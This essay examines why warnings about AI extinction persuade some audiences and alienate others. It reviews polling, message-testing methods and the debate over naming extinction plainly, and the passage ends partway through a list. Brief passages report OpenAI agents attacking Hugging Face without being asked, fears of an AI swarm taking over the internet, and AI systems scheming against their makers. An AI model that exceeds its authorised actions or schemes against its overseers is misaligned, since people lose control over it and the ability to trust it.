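# Why Arguments About AI Risk Persuade Some Audiences and Alienate Others

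## The warnings, the people who give them and how public response is measured

Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and technology executives have told the public that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A public claim of this kind is an extinction warning. Many people agree with such warnings when polled, but some of them give the matter no further thought, and other people are suspicious of whoever gives the warning. There are several possible explanations. The claim may sound like a film plot. Audiences may distrust the messenger, meaning the person or body they see as giving the warning, or think the messenger profits from it. People's politics, income or country may determine their response before they hear the warning. Polls and experiments provide evidence on all of these explanations, though several of the best-known figures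 measure something other than what headlines suggest.

### What the warnings claim

The argument about loss of control starts from the way companies build AI. Engineers train a system on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell by inspecting the system what it will aim at. If it became more capable than its overseers, and its aims differed from theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. People who make the extinction argument go further and say that if humans were in the way of something else such a system was doing, it could kill them all, even without hating them.

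Misuse can happen even when an AI does what its user wants. A terrorist group could use AI to help develop a pathogen, a government could use it for surveillance, and a fraudster could use it to clone a voice. The other popular arguments are that employers may replace workers with software and that children may become dependent on chatbots or get dangerous advice from them.

Lost jobs, damage to children and loss of privacy are familiar harms that people already see or can easily picture. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could already see "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Few people can picture humanity losing control of its machines as exactly. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which majorities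 of voters said that AI hurts privacy (63%) and job creation (56%).

Misuse can fall under either kind of warning, since an engineered plague could end humanity and a scam call is an ordinary nuisance. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may well be thinking of people misusing it.

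### Who has given them

The main public warnings run as follows.

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk.
- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google so as to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
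- **November 2023.** At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.
- **June 2024.** Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked their companies to let staff warn the public without reprisal. Their letter listed human extinction among the risks.
- **October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signers included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.
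- **September 2026.** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning of his own, and a dispute over the motives of everyone involved followed.

Over three and a half years, people who sell AI, people who quit their jobs over it and people who want it banned have all made much the same claim. A respondent who scoffs at "the AI warnings" may be scoffing at the claim or at whichever of these people comes to mind, and an ordinary poll question does not separate the two. Not all politicians have joined in the warnings. Ortutay and Sanders note that Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

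### How belief has moved

Pollsters have to keep a question's wording fixed to measure a trend, and the most useful American series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov. In April 2023, days after the first open letter, YouGov (2023) asked adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said very or somewhat. When YouGov (2023) asked the same question that November, 43% did. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

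In the first twenty months of prominent public warnings, the share of Americans worried about extinction fell by ten points. It might have fallen further without the warnings, but we can't tell from a poll. The starting figure may also be a little high because, as YouGov explained, the April 2023 question came third in its survey, and the questions people answer first can influence their answers to later ones. The share later rose by six points in three months. The June 2025 figure has a margin of error of about four points, so that rise is only just more than chance could produce.

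YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless concern has fallen among moderates, overall concern is now above its 2023 level.

Polls about AI in general show a similar dip and recovery, with one exception. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but no higher than the 40% of 2023. In YouGov's polling, the share expecting bad effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, then levelled off. YouGov (2026) found 46% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens the following spring. The exception is a question Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned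 or more excited. The share answering "more concerned" jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread and the first letters appeared. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, most recently in June 2026.

Politico's poll began on 13 September, a day after the New York Times reported Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of adults in the poll thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted development slowed but not stopped. In a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On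 8 October Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

The questions behind Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% from 2023 differ too much for the 27-point gap to be read as a surge. In another 2023 poll, for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 76% of voters already agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Answers to a question Quinnipiac has repeated also suggest that opinion has been steadier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. It was 53% at the end of September, after the loudest month of warnings so far.

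The table puts the extinction questions side by side. It includes a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Survey dates | Sample (US) | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
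| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs, 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 adult citizens | Same | 43% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain, 3,008 registered voters | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
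| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### What the wording does

The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% were measured four months apart, and some of the gap may reflect a change in opinion, but most of it probably does not. Politico's poll shows why. From one sample surveyed over the same days, a headline could report that 17% of Americans are almost certain AI could destroy humanity, that 37% see a significant risk or worse, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. News outlets chose the last figure and rounded it up to two thirds.

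More people can agree with a survey question when its wording is weaker. Calling extinction "likely" means giving it a high probability, so a person who puts the chance at one in ten should answer no to "likely" but could reasonably answer yes to "moderate risk". "Concerned" is less precise still, because it mixes how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. Most homeowners are concerned about fire without expecting one. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which has two hedges and a weaker verb than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race.

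People can also be concerned about AI without being scared of it. In spring 2026, YouGov let people choose any number of feelings from a list, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Landymore's headline about a terrified majority is based on the Politico risk question, which did not measure terror.

Offering a middle option also changes poll results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people take the middle option when a pollster offers one; 37% did so in Pew's. Only 9% call AI mostly good in Gallup's survey, which lets people say that it does equal amounts of harm and good, compared with 34% on Quinnipiac's question about daily life, which offers just the two sides. Roser concludes that the balance is negative either way. The direction of American opinion is therefore fairly secure,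 but how far it leans that way depends heavily on the form of the question.

Respondents may also have no settled view. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that on some questions around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when they can. Pollsters who leave that option out will push some of those people into an opinion. An October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov suggests that people hold such beliefs loosely. Android Central (2025) reported its finding that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine less intelligent than people could still do a lot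 of damage in the wrong hands, but they are hard to reconcile with what the people giving the warnings mean.

### Hearing, agreeing, ranking and acting

When campaigners complain that the public "isn't listening", they could mean any of four things.

The first is that people have never heard the warning. Surveys on this point tend to ask about AI in general. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, found that 78% of Americans say they have heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Someone can hear a lot about chatbots and homework without ever hearing a warning about extinction.

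Nearly all the polls above measure agreement. Agreeing takes no effort, and it reveals little about issue priority, which is how high people rank a problem against others. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction likely, but 6% placed AI among their top two issues. Action is different from both and includes votes, donations, calls to a legislator, and decisions to stop using a product. The 48% who told Politico's pollster that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause were only agreeing with a policy.

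Measuring awareness, agreement and priority separately helps show why a warning has had little effect. If people have not heard it, the problem is its reach, not its content or messenger. If they agree with it but rank it below grocery prices, a more convincing argument for the same claim will not help much, because they are already convinced.

### Level of agreement and persuasion effect

A second confusion is more serious because it affects who counts as "alienated". Suppose researchers show a warning to a random half of each of two audiences and show the other half nothing. In the first audience, 70% of those who saw nothing agree that AI threatens humanity, compared with 74% of those who saw the warning. In the second audience, the figures are 30% and 34%.

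The persuasion effect is the difference a message makes to people's answers, and here it is four points in both audiences. In the first, 70% of people who had not seen the warning agreed, compared with 74% of those who had. In the second, the figures were 30% and 34%. The second audience was sceptical to begin with, but someone who looked only at the people who had seen the warning might conclude that it had put that audience off. Backlash occurs when a message moves people away from the view it argues for. In the second audience, it would look like 30% agreement among those who saw nothing and 26% among those who saw the warning.

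A four-point gain can also be measured as a share of the people who were not yet convinced. In every hundred people, that is 4 out of 30 in the first audience and only 4 out of 70 in the second, so by this measure the warning did better among people who mostly agreed already. Percentage points are the usual measure and a sensible one, but a claim that one audience is "harder to persuade" can depend on which measure is used.

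Detecting small effects also requires large samples. If researchers split a standard poll of 1,000 people into halves, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about six points, too wide to distinguish a four-point effect from chance. Detecting four points with reasonable reliability takes roughly 2,000 people in each half. Showing that a message's effect differs by four points between two audiences takes about four times as many people in total. Many confident claims about which messages work on which groups are based on samples too small to support them.

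YouGov's figures by ideology can be misread in the same way. 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives worry about extinction, but these percentages show only how common the worry is in each group. The share of liberals who worry rose 19 points over three years, but news, products and politics contributed to that rise along with the warnings. The survey can't isolate the effect of the warnings because it has no comparison group of liberals who lived through the same period without them.

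### What each method can show

A poll can show how many people give an answer on a particular date and, if the wording stays the same, whether that share has changed, but not why it changed. The Express Tribune published the Politico results on the same day as a headline about rogue OpenAI agents and the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Americans who grew more worried that September could have been reacting to Amodei, to the hack, or to an election campaign in which AI had become an issue. Samples also differ in quality. YouGov recruits an opt-in panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population by age, race, education and past vote. This works well for many purposes but cannot correct for whatever makes a person join a survey panel.

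To test whether a message changes people's answers, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign people to see different messages, or none, and compare their responses. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age and everything else, so any difference beyond chance must come from the message. The main weakness is that the setting is unrealistic. Participants read a paragraph they might have scrolled past at home and answer a minute later, usually without seeing a rebuttal. The effect may fade within days, and some participants will guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

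Campaigns with a dozen candidate messages often use a MaxDiff test. Each participant sees a few of the messages, usually four or five, and picks the most and least compelling, then repeats this with different sets, perhaps ten times. The format gathers many comparisons from few choices. If someone shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices show which message they prefer in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C unknown. In the simplest scoring, analysts subtract a message's "worst" votes from its "best" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared. A hypothetical message that appeared 400 times, with 160 votes as best and 40 as worst, scores (160 − 40) / 400 = 0.30. More elaborate methods fit a statistical model of choice to the same data.

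The forced choice in a MaxDiff test stops people from rating everything highly, which is the usual problem with one-to-five scales. But the scores are relative, so one of the twelve messages will rank first even if all of them are ineffective. Participants are also judging what sounds compelling, and people are not especially good at predicting what would change their own minds, let alone anyone else's. A message can rank first because it matches what most participants already think, in which case its persuasion effect may be close to zero.

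Focus groups, in which a moderator leads perhaps eight people through a discussion, don't produce usable percentages, but they can show how people understand particular words and why they hold their views. For example, a group might hear "superintelligence" as a product name, or everyone might raise an objection the campaign never thought to answer. One forceful talker can also sway the whole group. Individual open-ended interviews avoid that problem, and YouGov has run a set of them about AI with an automated interviewer. One woman gave a reason for her distrust that a closed question on trust would have missed, saying of the companies that own AI, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits."

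### Who pays for the evidence

Much of the research on how the public receives these warnings comes from organisations that want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, commissions its own polls. One of them (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that half of Americans consider serious harm to humanity very likely if companies build advanced AI "without proper safeguards", a condition that explains much of the result. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the activist group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave examples in the question, including biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail. The examples encouraged respondents to say yes, and 63% did, while 17% said no.

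Polls paid for by campaign groups can still be accurate, and their results can be checked where an outside pollster has asked a similar question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards, from a sample of 1,007 likely voters. Three months later Quinnipiac, a university pollster with no campaign to run, found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent standards, even if that slowed development. The technical quality of campaign groups' polls also needs checking. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters. A simple random sample would reach that margin with about 435 people, so weighting presumably reduced the effective sample size by more than half.

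Businesses also have a stake in the results. Gallup researches young people and AI in partnership with GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology, and YouGov has published results from an automated interviewer that it sells. Unpublished studies are a harder problem. If a campaign or company tests ten messages and publishes only the two that worked, what it reports is true, but readers have no way to find out about the other eight.

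## Two views on whether to name extinction

The campaigners who fund much of this research disagree about whether to warn people of extinction. Most of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and some think advocates should say so. Others expect most listeners to stop listening if they do, and would rather talk about jobs and children and build support for regulation from there.

### The case for saying it plainly

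The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that worked for two decades on the technical problem of building advanced AI safely, then turned to raising the alarm. Its 2024 communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most capable systems. Well-wishers had advised its staff to be more diplomatic and conserve their credibility. They refused for three reasons. Other groups, many of them staffed by people who privately agreed with MIRI, were already taking the diplomatic approach, and none was taking the candid one. MIRI's staff also thought that audiences "know when they're being manipulated", and that only the full message would motivate measures as drastic as the ones they wanted.

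That last reason comes from MIRI's staff expecting legislative bargaining to turn most AI bills into "ineffective compromises". A legislator who sees AI as an ordinary industry with some safety problems will happily settle for an annual report, which would be reasonable for such an industry. On this view, legislators will hold out for more only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children".

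In 2025 two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. Some people thought they should have talked about job losses or bioterrorism instead. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls that approach "too clever by half". He argues that people tend to sound odd when they make arguments they consider secondary, because they leave out their real reason for caring. Listeners notice, and conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Soares also thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, which is too soon for advocates to lead people gradually from concern about deepfakes to concern about extinction.

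Soares thinks people can handle hearing about the risk of extinction if the speaker can handle talking about it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares writes that listeners pick up on social cues, so they treat the belief as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it. As support, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

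### Results with readers and lawmakers

The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that journalists often either praised it as a must-read or dismissed it. It also reported that various members of Congress said the book had been valuable to their thinking, though it was not yet clear whether they would act on it.

Soares has also described how the book got its advance praise. Of about seven national security professionals the pair approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Cold emails to famous people mostly got no reply. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some offered private praise. Soares is open about this filtering, but well-connected people who agree to read a book aren't representative of the public. The same is true of people who go to hear about one. *Views on AI Existential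 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people at a Harvard event on the book gave a median risk estimate of 70% afterward.

Jack Shanahan's qualified statement may be the most useful of the seven replies. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. So some readers can reject an extinction warning and still accept much of the policy that comes with it.

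ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, has more concrete results. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the team's meetings with members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers they met supported a statement naming extinction, although people had told the team that lawmakers would never do so. ControlAI (2026) later put the share at about half, with more than 110 UK supporters, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counted 125 signatories after sixteen months.

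Those signatures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They can't show that naming extinction worked better than another message would have, because ControlAI had no comparison group of lawmakers who heard about fraud or unemployment instead. The lawmakers had also chosen to accept a meeting, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban.

The briefings are also less blunt than "say it plainly" suggests. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Handing over the one-sentence statement of 2023 and letting the lawmaker read the list of signatories works better. Some of the persuasion may therefore come from seeing Geoffrey Hinton's name on that list rather than from the word "extinction".

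### The case for starting with familiar harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for the other approach. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations. They think the extinction argument is logically sound but has mobilised few people beyond those it reached early.

They argue first that politicians pay attention to problems the public ranks highly. When few voters care about an issue, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves, and in America in 2025 both the technology lobby and the Trump administration favoured faster development. Rules strong enough to reduce the risk therefore need a mobilised public. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health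 and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people mostly see AI as one of several things making life more pressured and less stable. A campaign can use this existing concern.

They also point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a young ChatGPT user, and the lawsuit that followed. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and Raine's death was an example any parent could imagine.

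Search data are weak evidence for such a large claim. A news story about a death and a lawsuit gives people far more names and details to search for than a single sentence about extinction does. Still, the timing suggests that a familiar harm can make people curious about regulation, which is the step this approach most depends on.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction warnings fail: people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and engage little with anything unconnected to their own lives. Extinction ranked last of six themes in their own message test, but it may have done so for other reasons, so their explanations need to be tested separately.

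**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and other psychologists developed in the 1980s, people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the other half about something else unpleasant. Everyone then rates, for example, an essay criticising their country, and the researchers expect those who wrote about death to judge it more harshly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will dismiss a warning like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it will set off the same defences.

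The inference goes somewhat beyond the experiments, because judging an unpatriotic essay more harshly is different from refusing to believe a warning. In *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*, Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025) describe consumer research as starting from the idea that people who are anxious about death invest in things that buffer the anxiety. A campaign that offers to prevent the deaths could conceivably be one of those things. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite work on families who avoid talking about cancer care. That work is more relevant, though a conversation about one relative's dying is still very different from a public warning about a technology.

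The evidence for the theory has also weakened over the past decade. A 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect of death reminders at 0.82 standard deviations, which is large. When 21 laboratories tested 2,220 participants in a joint repeat of a classic 1994 experiment, they found an effect of 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, then reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile commentary, called their review a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

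The theory's first step has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, studied 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death do make thoughts of death come to mind more easily, most strongly right after the reminder. The disputed step is the defensive reaction that is supposed to follow. The theory still has defenders, and one of its long-standing critics reports producing the effect in his own laboratory more than a dozen times. Even so, a campaign shouldn't rely heavily on it.

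A simpler problem is that reminders of death do not always put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report that the public responded with intense interest to the suicide of a young person. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. They explain this exception by noting that Hiroshima and the Second World War were within living memory. That may well be right, but it would mean that the response depends on whether people can relate a danger to something they know, and that the avoidance of death explains very little.

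A quantity that doubles every six months will be 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months and expects it to keep adding 1 every six months will predict 11. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people underestimate exponential growth in this way, even some who are educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this error makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research, feel unrealistic.

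This psychology is sound, and the bias probably affects how soon people think a danger could arrive. It has less to do with whether they accept the danger at all. People can understand the claim "We may lose control of machines that are smarter than us" without estimating how fast AI improves. The bias should also weaken some of the warnings that Trippenbach and colleagues prefer, since a person who underestimates how fast AI improves will underestimate how many jobs it can take over. And the public doesn't seem to think progress is slow, since most Americans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

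The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember a word better after judging whether it describes them than after judging, say, whether it rhymes with another word. Trippenbach and colleagues define it this way at one point, but they also use it for a broader claim that the memory experiments can't establish, namely that people don't engage with dangers they have never experienced.

The broader claim is still plausible. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for people who work on catastrophic risks, lists among the standard difficulties that people underestimate their personal risk and struggle to see a danger to a whole population as a danger to themselves. An extinction warning logically includes its listeners, but they may not feel that it does, and some people who favour plain warnings share this concern. Da Rui and Fournes,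 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, concede that much of the public may currently see the cause as abstract and pursued on behalf of future generations. They expect the movement to grow faster once people see that it protects them too.

### The September 2026 resignation

In September 2026, ten months after Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post warning of extinction. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

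Advocates of plain speech can reasonably cite the episode as support, since Coxon and Hubinger were blunter than Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril" and drew about a million.

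Lichtenberg's alternative explanation, which supports the other side, is that Coxon's post spread because familiar harms had already turned people against the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view between February and September. By September, 77% of respondents in one poll were worried about electricity prices, and at least 71% in two others opposed having a data centre nearby. Hinton's 2023 warning came before this discontent. Lichtenberg adds that luck may also have helped, since early attention brings a post more attention whatever its merits. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single episode, and 110 million views don't measure how many people agreed.

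### What each side gets wrong, according to the other

The most damaging charge against starting with familiar harms is that it is a bait and switch. A parent who signs up to protect children from chatbots, then learns that the organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence, may feel used. How fair the charge is depends on what the organisers hide. Job losses and harm to children are real problems, and Trippenbach and colleagues have published their reasons. Choosing which real concern to mention first isn't deceitful, but denying the larger fear when someone asks about it would be.

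The campaign might also win the wrong law. An age limit for chatbots, for example, would not restrict the training of more capable systems. A requirement for independent testing before release could help with both problems. Soares accepts that the solutions overlap a little but thinks the world is very unlikely to arrive at an adequate response while discussing something else. The international campaign group PauseAI, in its *Core Positions*, calls present harms "genuine" and says that addressing only those would be "a fundamental error". Trippenbach and colleagues are betting that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for broader rules.

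Both sides draw on the history of SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought politicians saw AI regulation as red tape on a promising industry, and that a bill requiring paperwork in response to a mortal danger looked "fishy" to them. He concedes that the episode fits both readings.

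PauseAI's experience of recruiting people through other grievances is discouraging. Its organisers once got their material into a Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art and recruited nobody. People who do join over other grievances may stay focused on them. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of new members were much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The Australian chapter still focuses its message to politicians on extinction, but this would presumably get harder as the membership grew.

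On the other side, a plain warning may lose the audience. MIRI's staff accepted in 2024 that people might discount them or stop inviting them for a while, but expected their reputation for straight talk to survive. One reader who replied to the strategy praised its honesty but wasn't persuaded. The reader put the chance of extinction below 20%, called the arguments vague and hard to falsify, and thought a shutdown premature.

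Fear can also make people give up. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists an unfavourable public reaction to fear among the difficulties, and advises asking only for things the audience can do. García Martínez met people who reasoned that a country unable to get videos of suicides off the internet had no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. Some critics also object that extinction talk distracts from harms already under way, but their complaint is about whom the warnings serve.

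### Moving from the present to the future

Many practitioners do something in between. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* tells the group's spokespeople: "Don't lead with science fiction. Lead with what people already see". It advises them to mention AI that writes emails, generates images and replaces customer service workers, and then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, gives similar advice in *How to discuss AI Risks*. It suggests starting from the ordinary wish that technology should work as intended and skipping the jargon. It still recommends saying "human extinction", which it prefers to "existential risk" as the plainer term.

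PauseAI differs from Trippenbach and colleagues on when to bring up extinction. They would allow a campaign to be about jobs or children from beginning to end, whereas PauseAI's spokespeople are supposed to get to superintelligence in the same conversation. This largely answers the charge of bait and switch and much of Soares's worry about time. García Martínez recommends a similar order for a different reason. Listeners can't follow a claim about AI systems that scheme against their makers until someone explains how companies build such systems, so the explanation has to start from what listeners already know.

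The weak point is the middle step. A listener may agree that chatbots are replacing call-centre workers and still see no reason why a better chatbot would kill anyone. The Australian estimate suggests that many people don't accept this step, even among those who care enough to join.

### Where the two views part

The two sides mostly focus on different audiences, and each could be right about its own. ControlAI's evidence comes from lawmakers who attended briefings of about 45 minutes and could ask questions. Trippenbach and colleagues are concerned with people who will see a sentence or two in passing. The first factual question is therefore whether a short extinction warning changes ordinary people's views less than a short message about a familiar harm, and whether it pushes any of them in the opposite direction.

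It also matters whether concern spreads from one harm to another. If people who become worried about chatbots and children also become more willing to support limits on the most powerful systems, then starting with familiar harms can lead to the laws that both sides want. If not, Soares is right that such campaigns will produce only laws about chatbots and children.

It also matters whether audiences notice when advocates hold something back, and whether they mind. Soares is confident that they do both, but offers as evidence only a handful of dinners and one vetoed bill. Trippenbach and colleagues don't address the point, although their strategy would be much less effective if Soares were right.

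The last disagreement is about how soon superintelligence will arrive, which no survey can settle. A campaign that starts with jobs and works up to superintelligence needs several years before superintelligence arrives.

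## The view that the warnings serve the people who give them

Many listeners doubt that people who warn about AI risk mean what they say, although campaigners who disagree about whether to name extinction mostly assume that listeners will think them sincere. These listeners ask what the speaker stands to gain, which is a fair question when the speaker runs a company that is about to sell shares. Perceived self-interest is an audience's belief that a messenger gains from being believed, whether or not this is true. Experiments can test how far it weakens a warning. The accusation of self-interest comes in several versions, which differ on who gains and sometimes contradict one another. All of them were circulating in the autumn of 2026.

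### From a resignation to a share offering

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He expected readers to suspect a publicity motive, and wrote that the builders' fear that AI could kill everyone was "not a marketing stunt". He added that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic colleague who backed Coxon, also admitted that the company had no plan yet. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

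Coxon's thread had reached 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the company Coxon had just accused of recklessness, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

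1. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product.
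3. Democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

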